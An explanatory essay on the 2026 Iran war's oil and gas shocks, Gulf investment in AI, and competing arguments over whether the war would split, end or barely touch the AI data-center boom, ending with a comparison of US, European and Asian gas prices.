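# The Iran war, Gulf investment in AI and the energy costs of data centers

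## The war, the oil shock and the AI boom before it

The 2026 Iran war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes across Iran, and it was still going on in early December. The fighting choked off one of the world's main routes for oil and gas. It also endangered the Arab states of the Persian Gulf, which had become important to the artificial intelligence industry. Their state investment funds were investing in American AI companies, and their governments were offering land and cheap energy for data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Data centers use a great deal of electricity, so higher fuel prices could also affect AI. Within a month, commentators were arguing about how much the war would hurt the AI boom and which companies would be harmed.

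### From the first strikes to a low-grade conflict

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials while Washington and Tehran were still negotiating over Iran's nuclear program. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. Iranian forces also warned ships away from the Strait of Hormuz, the passage between Iran and Oman through which tankers leave the Gulf. They attacked some ships and laid mines, and on 4 March Iran declared the strait closed.

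Before the war, about 20 million barrels of crude oil and refined products passed through the strait each day, close to a fifth of world consumption. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), natural gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it, also took this route. By March the oil flow had fallen to a trickle, according to the International Energy Agency's *Oil Market Report* (2026). The agency (IEA), which was set up by oil-importing countries, called it the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. Unable to ship much of their oil, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) began to shut down some of their production.

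The usual measure of the shock is the price of Brent crude, a North Sea oil that serves as the world benchmark. Brent started the year at $61 a barrel and climbed to about $73 by the eve of the war, as traders came to expect a conflict. It passed $100 on 12 March and ended the month at $118. The US Energy Information Administration's *Crude oil and petroleum product prices increased sharply in the first quarter* (2026) found that the first-quarter rise was the largest of any quarter, after inflation, in data going back to 1988.

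On 8 April the United States and Iran began a two-week ceasefire brokered by Pakistan, and on 21 April President Donald Trump extended it indefinitely. The truce did little to lower oil prices, because the strait stayed mostly shut. Peace talks in Islamabad failed on 12 April, and the next day the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports, so each side was now blocking the other's trade. On 29 April Brent crude was back at $118 a barrel.

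Oil prices fell as shipping looked likely to resume. From mid-May, Brent dropped by more than a dollar a day on average, according to the EIA's *Petroleum markets responded to disruptions in the Middle East* (2026). On 17 June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war and lift both blockades. It gave negotiators 60 days to settle the final terms. Stranded tankers sailed out, and by 1 July Brent was at about $72 a barrel, roughly its price before the first strike.

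That lasted a week. Iran attacked several commercial ships in the strait, and the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. Brent was back above $100 by 23 July. In September the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, launched their own offensive, and in October they fired drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia.

By late autumn the war had slowed, with neither a peace process nor a return to the bombing of March. On 12 November Trump said the United States could do without an agreement (Erickson, 2026, *Trump says US does not "need" Iran deal*). He also told Vice President JD Vance, who had been part of the peace effort, to concentrate on crime and corruption at home. Attacks on tankers continued. Brent traded at about $95 in late November and closed at $89.89 on 7 December, according to AsiaOne's *Oil settles down almost 2% on mixed supply outlook* (2026), with traders expecting an oil surplus before long despite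 the attacks.

### What the oil price does and does not measure

Published figures for Brent during the war often disagree, mainly because some give the futures price and others the spot price. The futures price, which the account above follows, is the price in a contract for delivery in a coming month. The spot price is what a buyer pays for a physical cargo available almost immediately. The two stay close in calm markets, but in a shortage refiners that need crude immediately will pay well over the futures price. Spot Brent reached $138 on 7 April, according to ENGINE's *EIA forecasts elevated oil prices in the first half of 2026* (2026), while the futures price never closed a quarter above $118.

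Spot Brent reached its highest monthly average in October, at $124, according to the November edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). That was above April's $117, even though far less oil was missing by then. The EIA estimates that Middle Eastern producers were holding back 2.5 million barrels a day in October, down from a peak of 10.9 million in May. Prices were higher partly because the world had run down its stocks over the summer and had less in reserve. Attacks on tankers, in the Black Sea as well as around the Middle East, had also made ships scarce and expensive. The EIA expected the world to use 2 million barrels a day less in 2026 than in 2025, with much of the drop in China. Without that fall in demand, prices would presumably have gone higher still. Spot Brent was under $100 by 4 November.

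Oil futures also cover delivery far ahead, so their prices are a rough guide to what traders expect. In late November, a barrel for delivery in the nearest month cost about $95 and one for delivery a year later cost about $76, according to Rebecca Patterson and Ishaan Thakker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Gulf’s Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe*. The $19 gap implies that traders thought most of the disruption would pass. But the year-ahead price had been under $68 when the war began. Patterson and Thakker put the increase at 13 percent and read it as a sign that investors expect the war to keep oil prices higher for longer, even as supplies return to normal.

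The $76 should be treated with some caution because a year-ahead price is closer to an average over possible futures than to a prediction of any one of them. If traders gave even odds to a settlement that takes oil to $62 and a long conflict that holds it at $90, the contract would also trade at about $76, even though nobody expected to pay that amount. In November the EIA made a similar forecast of $77 for the last quarter of 2027. But its forecast for Brent's average over 2027 had risen from about $79 in May to $86 by November. In July, just after the memorandum, it had expected oil production and trade to be nearly back to normal by the end of 2026.

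The oil price is also an indirect measure of what affects data centers, because American power stations burn very little oil. They burn a lot of natural gas, which has its own markets and prices. The oil price better tracks the wider economic strain of the war. More expensive fuel and shipping raised inflation around the world, and several central banks had raised interest rates by December, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Higher rates make it more expensive to build anything with borrowed money, including data centers.

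### How the AI industry worked in early 2026

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large collection of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the process of setting those numbers. Developers run huge amounts of text, images and practice problems through thousands of chips at once, often for months, while software gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. Inference is running the finished model whenever somebody uses it.

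A developer pays for training before the new model has earned anything, and can in principle postpone it. Inference costs come later, as customers use the model. Each question uses a little computing and electricity, but an AI agent working through a long task on its own can use as much as very many questions.

OpenAI and Anthropic are AI laboratories, companies whose main business is to build models and sell access to them, either by subscription or by charging for the amount of text a model processes. They rented most of their computing from hyperscalers, the companies that own and run very large data centers. The main American hyperscalers are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. The hyperscalers bought most of their AI chips from Nvidia, a Californian company that designs chips and has them made by other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan.

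When a business pays Anthropic to use Claude, Anthropic passes part of that money to a hyperscaler as rent for computing. The hyperscaler uses the rent to pay its electricity supplier and staff, and to recover what it has already spent on the building and the chips. The owner of the data center therefore usually gets the power bill first, and how much of it the tenant ends up paying depends on the rental contract.

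Real companies fit this scheme only loosely. Alphabet and Meta trained their own models, and Meta built data centers mainly for its own use. Google and Amazon designed AI chips that competed with Nvidia's, and Anthropic used both companies' chips. Elon Musk's xAI, a laboratory, ran its own data centers in Memphis. A hyperscaler could also rent computing power to a laboratory, own shares in it and compete with it at the same time. Microsoft held a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google held stakes in Anthropic.

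Hyperscalers' spending on data centers, chips and power equipment is capital expenditure, meaning spending on assets that last for years. Accountants spread the cost over each asset's working life. If a company buys $6 billion of servers and expects them to last six years, it spends the cash when it pays the supplier, but its reported profit falls by only about $1 billion a year. This makes the spending look like less of a burden than it is. The spending is also hard to reverse, because a half-built data center earns nothing and a finished one needs tenants for a decade or more, whatever happens to power prices or interest rates.

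By early 2026, AI spending had grown large enough to strain even very profitable companies. Hyperscalers, which had long paid for their data centers out of earnings, were now borrowing as well. The AI laboratories depended on outside money because they were spending more than they took in. They raised it by selling shares privately to technology companies, venture capital firms and other large investors. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also widely expected to hold an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares to the general public.

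Some of the largest outside investors were sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. The Gulf's funds grew out of oil and gas income, and are partly meant to give their countries other sources of income. MGX, a state-backed technology investor in Abu Dhabi, had invested in OpenAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority had invested in Anthropic. In January 2025 MGX also joined OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank as a founding funder of Stargate, a plan for a network of AI data centers in the United States. Gulf governments and companies had also announced far larger sums, but many of these were pledges that may or may not turn into contracts and payments.

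Companies were also building AI data centers in the Gulf. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 was building Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt data center project. OpenAI was one of its intended users. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The money behind these investments depended on export volumes as well as the oil price. Even at $118 a barrel, a country earned nothing from oil it could not ship. Saudi Arabia has a pipeline to the Red Sea and the UAE has one to the Gulf of Oman, so both could send part of their oil around the Strait of Hormuz, though the Saudi line was out of action for a time before it restarted in the autumn. Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar had no such outlet for their oil, and Qatar's LNG could leave only by ship through the strait.

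## The argument that the war would split the AI boom in two

On 25 March 2026, in the fourth week of the war, the Bloomberg technology columnist Parmy Olson argued that the fighting could divide the AI boom but was unlikely to end it. She argued that the companies that own data centers would be the most exposed, while laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic would be better protected. The Star reprinted the column as *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two*, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) and the Taipei Times also reprinted it.

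The Week's *Could the Iran war pop the AI bubble?* discussed Olson alongside writers who feared a crash of the whole industry. Her claim was narrower, and it is right only if the war seriously harms the owners of data centers but does little harm to the laboratories.

### Gulf money and an American war

Olson began by saying that Gulf states were helping to pay for the American effort to lead the world in AI, but that the United States had started a war that put their investments at risk. She put the amount at stake at $2 trillion in long-term pledges, which she attributed only to "some estimates."

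She called this money precarious without explaining what would stop it. The war could plausibly do so in at least two ways. Governments that cannot ship their oil have less to invest, and missile attacks create more urgent needs for spending. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week, raised the second possibility, that sovereign wealth funds might move planned AI investments to security at home.

But if Gulf investors pulled back, a laboratory trying to raise money might be hurt more than Microsoft. Gulf state funds held stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which depended on outside investors, while hyperscalers still paid for much of their building out of their own earnings. Olson did not mention these stakes. Her case for a split therefore has to rest mainly on revenue and running costs.

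### Two businesses inside one boom

Olson wrote that investors had long treated AI as a single business when it was two, the hyperscalers' hugely expensive infrastructure business and the laboratories' cheaper software business.

Investors had begun to distinguish between AI companies before the war. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) found that the average correlation between the share prices of the large public hyperscalers had fallen from 80 percent to 20 percent since June 2025. Investors had turned away from infrastructure companies that were borrowing to build while their operating earnings were under pressure, and had rewarded companies whose spending clearly brought in revenue.

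So the war could have widened an existing division, though this division was different from Olson's. Goldman Sachs was comparing infrastructure companies with each other, and the laboratories had no public shares to compare. Olson put all the hyperscalers in the exposed group, regardless of how much debt they had.

The software business also looks cheaper partly because the hyperscalers have bought the buildings and chips. The laboratories pay them rent, so one group can't easily do badly for long without affecting the other.

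### Why the laboratories looked safer

Olson began her case for the laboratories with their sales. She wrote that Anthropic's annualized revenue had more than doubled in three months to $19 billion and that OpenAI's was around $25 billion. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company that takes in $1.6 billion in a month has a run rate of about $19 billion, even if it took in far less over the previous twelve months.

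Both figures came from unnamed people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) put Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, about $14 billion a few weeks before the article and more than $19 billion by early March. OpenAI was growing more slowly. The Standard's *OpenAI tops US$25 billion in annualized revenue* said its run rate had risen 17 percent in two months, from $21.4 billion, citing a report in the technology publication The Information that Reuters could not verify. Still, growth of 17 percent every two months would multiply revenue by about two and a half in a year. Anthropic's run rate passed $30 billion in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026), and $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), which put OpenAI's at over $40 billion.

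Olson thought this growth looked sustainable, unlike the earlier excitement over crypto and the metaverse, because consumers, businesses and governments were all paying for the product. She expected business clients to keep their contracts through the war because they would want AI to make their organizations more efficient in an uncertain economy.

That is plausible, but she gave no figures for renewals or cancellations, and there was little history to go on. In April more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year on Claude, Axios reported. That number had doubled in less than two months, so about half of them had only just reached that level, and nobody knew what they would do in a recession. A business that pays by the amount of text processed can also cut its bill without canceling. And OpenAI was spending cash quickly, as Olson acknowledged, so it would still need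 investors even if loyal customers made its income more secure.

Olson also said that the laboratories were not "directly exposed" to energy costs in the way that data center owners were. The owners could still pass those costs on, either at once or when a rental contract came up for renewal, so the laboratories' protection might be only temporary.

Her last reason was that laboratories can postpone training. She argued that inference is a lower and more evenly spread load than training, although she granted that its costs add up for a company like OpenAI, which claimed 900 million weekly users. If energy became too expensive, a laboratory could delay its next model and concentrate on selling its existing ones.

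Inference can draw less power than training at any moment and still cost more in total. A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days would use 240 gigawatt-hours, while a service that answers questions at a steady 50 megawatts would use about 440 gigawatt-hours over a year. Inference can be easier to manage, but a laboratory cannot postpone it without turning customers away.

Olson did not discuss the drawbacks of delaying a model. Strong sales of coding models drove Anthropic's growth, according to Chi-gyu Hwang of the Korean news site DigitalToday. Customers who want the best coding model could leave for a rival that had kept training. A laboratory that had already reserved computing power might also owe rent on it even if it trained nothing.

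Where a delay did save the laboratories money, much of the saving would come from renting less, and the hyperscalers would lose business that they had built data centers to serve. This is probably the best argument for a split, because the laboratories could protect themselves at the hyperscalers' expense.

### Why the data center owners looked exposed

Olson wrote that the hyperscalers' $1.15 trillion buildout relied on cheap, reliable energy. She gave no source or period for the figure, but it matches a Morgan Stanley forecast of spending through 2027. TechRadar's *US hyperscalers set to spend nearly $1.2 trillion in just three years* took the forecast from a post on X and compared it with $477 billion for 2022 to 2024. By March the forecast was probably out of date, and Olson had, if anything, understated how much spending was at risk. Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year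 as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were planning to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Her main concern about energy was natural gas, which she said provided about 40 percent of the power for American data centers. The figure comes from the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, which puts gas at over 40 percent, renewables at 24 percent, nuclear at about 20 percent and coal at about 15 percent. The IEA also expected gas to be the largest source of additional power for these data centers up to 2030. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, slow grid connections had led developers to propose a large number of projects with gas generators on site, mostly in the United States, although many were at an early stage.

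This is good evidence that data centers depend on gas-fired power, but weaker evidence about what their owners pay. The IEA counts the electricity that a data center physically consumes, including whatever mix the local grid supplies, not the contracts its owner has signed. A company with a fixed-price contract for wind power may still draw much of its electricity from gas plants, but a rise in the gas price would not immediately change what it pays under that contract.

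Olson's argument also depends on the war raising the price of the gas that American power stations burn. Most of that gas comes from North American wells and does not pass through the Strait of Hormuz. She wrote simply that the war was "driving up prices."

She also called the hyperscalers the companies most exposed to a changing financial landscape, but said little about what she meant. She probably meant their debt. A week into the war, Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft had $969 billion of commitments, according to the credit-rating company Moody's. Of this, $662 billion was for data center leases that had not yet started. The five had also issued about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with $40 billion in 2020.

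The Information explained how the war could make borrowing more expensive. High oil prices tend to raise inflation and, with it, interest rates. A long war would also slow the economy and increase the US government's deficit, which could push rates up further.

For the richest companies, the direct cost looks manageable. If interest rates rose by one percentage point, borrowing another $121 billion would cost about $1.2 billion more a year, a small sum next to $650 billion of planned spending. Lenders were also still willing to lend. The Information reported that Amazon sold roughly $50 billion of bonds in the second week of the war and had orders for more. A loss of confidence among investors would be more serious. In December, Goldman Sachs had judged that investor appetite or supply bottlenecks were more likely than a lack of cash to limit the hyperscalers' spending.

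### Why Nvidia looked more exposed still

Olson thought that Nvidia was "perhaps the most exposed of all." It was the world's most valuable public company, worth more than $4 trillion, and it got most of its revenue from selling chips to hyperscalers. Anything that slowed data center construction would reduce its orders, and it lacked the steady monthly income that Alphabet and Amazon got from cloud customers.

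The difference can be large. A hyperscaler that owns a million chips and buys another 400,000 each year could halve its purchases and still have more chips to rent out next year than it has now, provided that few of the old ones wear out. Its revenue could keep growing while Nvidia's sales to it fell by half. Goldman Sachs had similarly argued that an eventual slowdown in the growth of spending threatened the valuations of AI infrastructure stocks in general, which had returned 44 percent on average in 2025 while analysts' forecasts of their earnings had risen by only 9 percent.

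Olson argued that the war also threatened the supply of chips. TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan, which got about a third of its fuel from the Middle East and most of its helium, a gas used in chipmaking, from Qatar. An Iranian drone attack had just cut Qatar's helium production, and she warned that chip output could take months to recover fully. She also doubted the future of a deal to sell 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which the US government had approved in November 2025.

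Falling supply and falling demand, which Olson called a double whammy, partly offset each other. If TSMC could not make enough chips, waiting customers would take whatever it produced, so a drop in orders would at first shorten the queue. Nvidia's sales would fall further only if orders dropped below what TSMC could still make.

### What Olson asserted and what she hedged

Olson stated as fact that the war was driving up energy prices, that gas was the largest source of power for American data centers, and that the attack in Qatar had reduced helium production. She was fairly firm that the laboratories had no direct exposure to energy costs and could tolerate a delay in training.

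Her forecasts were much more cautious. She wrote that energy costs "threaten" to make data centers more expensive, that the aftershocks "appear" less likely to end the boom than to split it, and that the labs are "more insulated," which is weaker than saying they are safe. She did not predict that the hyperscalers would cut their spending, and she gave no amounts or dates. She did say that the outlook for infrastructure would grow more fragile the longer the war went on, so it is reasonable to judge her argument on later evidence as well as on the first few weeks.

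Almost any outcome is compatible with forecasts as cautious as these. To test the argument, it helps to state its claims more bluntly than Olson did:

1. The war raises the cost of power for data centers.
2. Higher energy costs hurt the owners of data centers more than the laboratories that rent from them.
3. Chip output suffers because Taiwan runs short of helium or fuel.
4. Gulf money for AI becomes uncertain, with investors delaying, shrinking or canceling what they have pledged.
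5. The buildout of data centers slows while the laboratories' revenue holds up.

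## The rival views: a threat to the whole boom, or to little of it

Olson expected the war to hurt some AI companies and largely spare others. Other commentators feared that it could end the whole AI boom, including at the laboratories. A third view, that the war would have little effect on any AI investment, gained support over the summer as the world economy held up better than forecasters had expected.

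### How the war could bring down the whole boom

On 31 March, *Big Tech's $635 billion AI spending faces energy shock test* (Swift, 2026) reported a warning from Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global Visible Alpha, which collects analysts' forecasts of company results. Otto thought persistently high oil prices could force technology companies to revise their spending plans in the first and second quarters. Cuts could then bring a "really meaningful correction in all equity markets."

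Before the war, S&P Global estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about $635 billion in 2026, close to Bloomberg's figure of $650 billion for the same four. They had spent $383 billion in 2025 and $80 billion in 2019. If they had cut their 2026 plans by 10 percent, they would still have spent about $572 billion, 49 percent more than in 2025. But investors had bought shares expecting the full increase, so even 49 percent growth could have disappointed them.

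In *CERAWeek 2026*, an article on an energy conference in Houston, Otto (2026) also described a milder possibility, that companies might move some of their spending to 2027 and 2028. She thought this might explain some of the recent weakness in Nvidia's shares.

Her argument depends on a sequence of events. Expensive energy leaves consumers and businesses with less to spend on other things, so economic growth slows. Technology companies then earn less while paying more for power, so they build less. Investors sell AI shares, and the whole market falls because those shares make up so much of it.

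When Otto spoke, energy prices had risen but, as Swift noted, no technology company had signaled a cut in spending. Otto said only that a pullback could set off the fall "if in fact energy prices are not reflected in earnings." She presumably meant that analysts' profit forecasts did not yet allow for higher energy costs, so weak results would surprise investors. Her evidence was that oil executives at the conference, including Chevron's Mike Wirth, thought markets had not fully taken in the loss of oil supply. The executives know a lot about oil, but their view is only indirect evidence about the profits of Microsoft or Meta.

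A sequence like this can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. If slower growth, lower earnings, spending cuts and a market crash each had a 60 percent chance of following from the step before, the chance of all four happening in sequence would be about 13 percent.

The size of the slowdown matters too. Futurism's *Curtain Call* quoted Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, as saying that AI spending would "evaporate" in a recession. But most forecasters did not expect the oil shock to cause one. About five weeks into the war, the Swiss bank Julius Baer estimated in *Iran war escalation* that oil would have to stay above $175 a barrel for several months to trigger a recession and a reset in financial markets. The bank gave this a probability of less than 5 percent. Even spot Brent, the more extreme measure, had reached only $138 in April.

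The World Trade Organization (WTO) also expected a modest effect. Its chief economist, Robert Staiger, said that if energy prices stayed high all year, world growth in 2026 would fall from 2.8 to 2.5 percent. Gizmodo reported this forecast under the headline *Higher Oil Prices From Trump's Iran War Risk Killing the AI Boom*, which is much more alarming than the forecast.

### Debt as a second route to a crash

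The war could also threaten the boom without causing a recession, by making it harder to borrow. In April, The National (2026) asked investors about three dangers: the war, an AI bubble, and strain among the private equity firms and non-bank lenders that were helping to pay for data centers. Hamza Dweik of Saxo Bank warned that a sustained rise in oil prices could raise companies' refinancing costs. Dweik thought all three dangers were unlikely to strike together but that investors could not rule it out.

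Higher rates would do the most harm to companies with a lot of debt and thin profits. Suppose a data center developer owes $10 billion at 6 percent interest and earns $700 million a year before interest. After paying $600 million in interest, it has $100 million left. If it has to refinance at 8 percent, its interest rises to $800 million and it loses $100 million a year, even though its data centers are just as full.

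Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel made a broader version of this argument in The Atlantic. They thought even a slowdown in AI construction could make lenders doubt the huge sums already committed, with effects that would be "devastating for many," as The Week quoted them. They feared that losses would spread from technology companies to banks, private lenders and ordinary investors. Olson's distinction between hyperscalers and laboratories would then matter little, because the laboratories depend on outside investors too.

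The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, also saw a danger in June, but it did not depend on the war. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) found that the five largest hyperscalers were set to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined, and that these commitments were growing faster than their earnings. Each company may be spending heavily because it expects only a few to dominate the market. That can be reasonable for each of them and still produce more data centers than customers will pay for. The BIS compared the boom with the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors put more money into useful inventions than they could earn back and a recession followed.

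If the BIS is right, disappointing returns could cause AI investment to collapse whatever the price of oil. The war would then be one possible trigger among several. In early June, for example, technology shares fell sharply after the chip designer Broadcom gave a disappointing forecast for its AI business. They fell again after data showed that US employers had added 172,000 jobs in a month, nearly double what Wall Street had expected. Ma (2026), in *Markets face triple threat of Iran war reigniting, AI bubble popping*, explained that the strong jobs figures made a rise in interest rates more likely. Investors were worried about rates partly because the economy was coping so well with expensive oil, which is almost the reverse of Otto's sequence.

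Markets reacted fairly mildly to the war itself. World share prices fell by 9 percent between late February and the end of March, according to the BIS, compared with 17 percent in the 1990 Gulf War and 19 percent after the US tariff increases of 2025. They then recovered strongly. The BIS worried that investors had become too calm, partly because they expected a quick and lasting end to the conflict.

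### Why the war might do little harm to AI

The best-known evidence for the more optimistic view came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). On 8 July, its *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) projected that world growth would slow from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.0 percent in 2026. The IMF judged that strong demand for AI was partly offsetting the damage from the war.

It based this partly on an unexpectedly good first quarter. The world economy grew at an annualized rate of 3.0 percent, against a forecast of 2.7 percent, and countries that export AI hardware accounted for much of the difference. Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia beat their forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. South Korea grew at a rate of 7.5 percent, more than four times the forecast, despite relying heavily on energy from the Middle East.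 Otto had thought Asia was particularly exposed because of its reliance on that energy.

But the war began on 28 February, so it affected only one month of that quarter. Factories could still draw on stocks of fuel and materials, and oil from storage was replacing much of the lost supply. The IMF also assumed that the Strait of Hormuz would begin to reopen in mid-July, but the ceasefire collapsed on the day the IMF published its forecast.

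October therefore provided a better test. With the strait still disrupted and oil above $100, the IMF raised its global growth forecast for 2026 slightly, to 3.1 percent. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, attributed the improvement largely to continued investment in AI infrastructure. In April, the IMF had forecast growth of 3.1 percent if the conflict was short and 2.5 percent in an adverse scenario with oil at $100 a barrel. By October it expected oil to average about $96 over the year, close to the price in the adverse scenario, but its growth forecast matched the one for a short conflict.

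AI was only one reason for this. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reported the IMF's estimate that closing the strait would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points if nothing had made up for the lost oil. The actual loss was about 0.3 points. Gulf producers found other export routes, countries elsewhere pumped more, and buyers used up their stocks. The world economy also needed less oil to begin with.

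Stanley (2026) reports in *Shock Absorbers* that a dollar of output, after inflation, takes roughly half as much energy as it did in 1980, and that oil's share of that energy has fallen from about half in 1973 to less than a third. Together, these figures suggest that a dollar of output needs only about a third as much oil as it did in the 1970s. A $40 rise in the price of a barrel, in constant dollars, would therefore take about a third as large a share of the world's income as it would have then.

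That makes a recession less likely, which helps AI companies because their customers keep spending. But most of the economy can become more efficient while AI, a fast-growing industry, uses more electricity, so the comparison with the 1970s cannot show how the war affects the cost of running a data center.

The IMF reported that by July, LNG prices had risen by about 50 percent in Asia and 25 percent in Europe since the start of the war, but the US benchmark gas price by only about 10 percent. It also reported that more than 80 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had beaten analysts' profit forecasts for the first quarter, and that analysts had made few changes to their forecasts for industries sensitive to energy prices. So the earnings shock that Otto feared had not arrived by then.

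The IMF's main finding was that AI had protected the world economy from the war, but it did not claim that AI investment was safe or that the war could not hurt it. In the same July report, it warned that investors might lower their expectations of AI profits, and that investment could then "retrench abruptly" and share prices fall sharply. The more the world economy relies on AI for growth, the more damage this would do. In August the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called AI a growth engine for the global economy, according to Outlook Business' *Global economy in tug of war between oil shock and AI boom*. By October, only 32 economies accounted for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April, Xinhua reported.

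The IMF and the pessimists largely agree about how bad an AI crash would be, but differ more over how likely the war is to cause one. The IMF's reassurance also holds only while countries can keep drawing on their oil stocks. In October it warned that stocks were nearing levels at which prices could jump.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions. The table shows the answers that would best support each view, including some that its supporters did not state.

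| Question | The whole boom is at risk | The boom splits | AI is largely insulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the energy shock reach data centers? | Yes, through power prices or a weaker economy | Yes, mainly through the price of natural gas | Barely, because most American gas is produced at home |
| How much does energy matter to AI costs? | Enough to change spending plans | A lot for data center owners, much less for laboratories | Too little to outweigh demand for AI |
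| Does Gulf capital leave? | Yes, and other investors become nervous too | Yes, and data center owners suffer most | No, or other investors replace it |
| Does financing dry up? | Yes, for almost everyone | It becomes harder for hyperscalers, while laboratories can still raise money | No, because profits and investor confidence hold up |

Olson's view depends most on the two energy questions. If the war barely affects American power prices, or if electricity is a small part of what AI costs, she loses her main reason for expecting data center owners to suffer more than their tenants. The owners' debts could still cause trouble, but the harm would then depend on how much each company had borrowed, so Oracle might suffer while Microsoft did not.

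A general crash could happen even if every American data center paid the same for power as before, because higher oil prices could still raise inflation and interest rates around the world. This makes the fear of a crash harder to refute with energy prices alone, so financing is a better test. If hyperscalers and laboratories could both raise very large sums while oil was above $100, the war had not cut off their funding, though it might have made it more expensive.

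The Gulf is harder to fit into any of the three views because the war affected it directly. In October the IMF expected Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3 percent in 2026, after forecasting growth of 1.7 percent in July. It expected Kuwait's and Qatar's economies to shrink by more than 10 percent. Gulf governments could have much less to invest even while the rest of the world economy grew. But a fall in Gulf investment would endanger the AI boom only if it was a large part of the boom's funding, or if the companies that relied on it could not find other investors.

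Even a crash during the war would not prove that the war caused it. If AI shares fell after oil prices jumped and borrowing costs rose, Otto's explanation would look strong. If they fell because customers were buying less AI than expected, while energy prices were steady, the BIS's explanation would fit better.

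## Did the war raise electricity costs for data centers?

Olson's argument that the war would hurt data center owners depended largely on the war raising the price of the natural gas that American power stations burn, which it hasn't done so far. By October, gas in Europe and East Asia cost more than two and a half times its prewar price, while gas in the United States was slightly cheaper than in 2025. Electricity prices roughly doubled in most of Europe. American electricity prices rose too, but mainly because of extreme weather, an overstretched grid and demand from data centers.

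### Why the same shortage had opposite effects

A tanker can carry crude oil from almost any export port to almost any refinery on a coast, so a shortage in one place soon raises prices everywhere. Gas is harder to move. Without a pipeline, it has to travel as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which requires special tankers, a terminal that can turn the liquid back into gas, and a liquefaction plant that takes years to build. The world exports almost half of its oil but less than 30 percent of its gas, and most of that gas goes by pipeline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Iran Conflict on Natural Gas Prices* (2026).

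The United States is the world's largest exporter of LNG, but its export plants were already running at 99.6 percent of their peak capacity just before the war, according to Argus Media's *US gas prices unlikely to jump on US-Iran war* (2026). When Qatar stopped exporting, buyers in Europe and Asia could therefore pay more for American cargoes, but they could not draw much more gas away from American power stations.

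The extra money therefore went to companies with LNG to sell, such as Venture Global, and not to most gas drillers, which sell much of their output at the domestic price. Gas Processing News' *While Asia and Europe scramble for natural gas* described a domestic glut that spring. At the Waha trading hub in West Texas, the price had been below zero almost every day that year because the pipelines out of the region were full, and some producers had to pay others to take their gas. Futures at Henry Hub in Louisiana, the US benchmark, fell by as much as 12 percent after the war began, to a 17-month low of $2.52 per million British thermal units (MMBtu).

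The American and European gas markets were separate enough that prices moved in opposite directions after Iran struck Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex in March. Soraghan (2026) reported in *Why natural gas bills aren't rising like prices at the pump* that a European benchmark jumped 13 percent while the U.S. Henry Hub price fell by 2 cents. Kenneth Medlock, an energy economist at Rice University, told Soraghan that the war could even make American gas cheaper. Many wells in West Texas produce both oil and gas, so if high oil prices lead companies to pump more oil there, they will also produce more gas, which they have trouble selling.

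The EIA's November outlook compared Henry Hub prices with two benchmarks, the Dutch Title Transfer Facility (TTF) for Europe and the Japan-Korea Marker (JKM) for East Asia. All prices below are per MMBtu.

| Benchmark | Earlier price | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| TTF (Europe) | $11.27 in February 2026 | $28.51 in October 2026 |
| JKM (East Asia) | $10.82 in February 2026 | $28.59 in October 2026 |
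| Henry Hub (United States) | $3.53 on average in 2025 | $3.37 on average in 2026 (forecast) |

In October, gas cost roughly $25 more per MMBtu in Europe than in Louisiana. Normally, traders would ship more American gas to Europe until the gap shrank to about the cost of liquefying and transporting it. The gap persisted because there was almost no spare export capacity.

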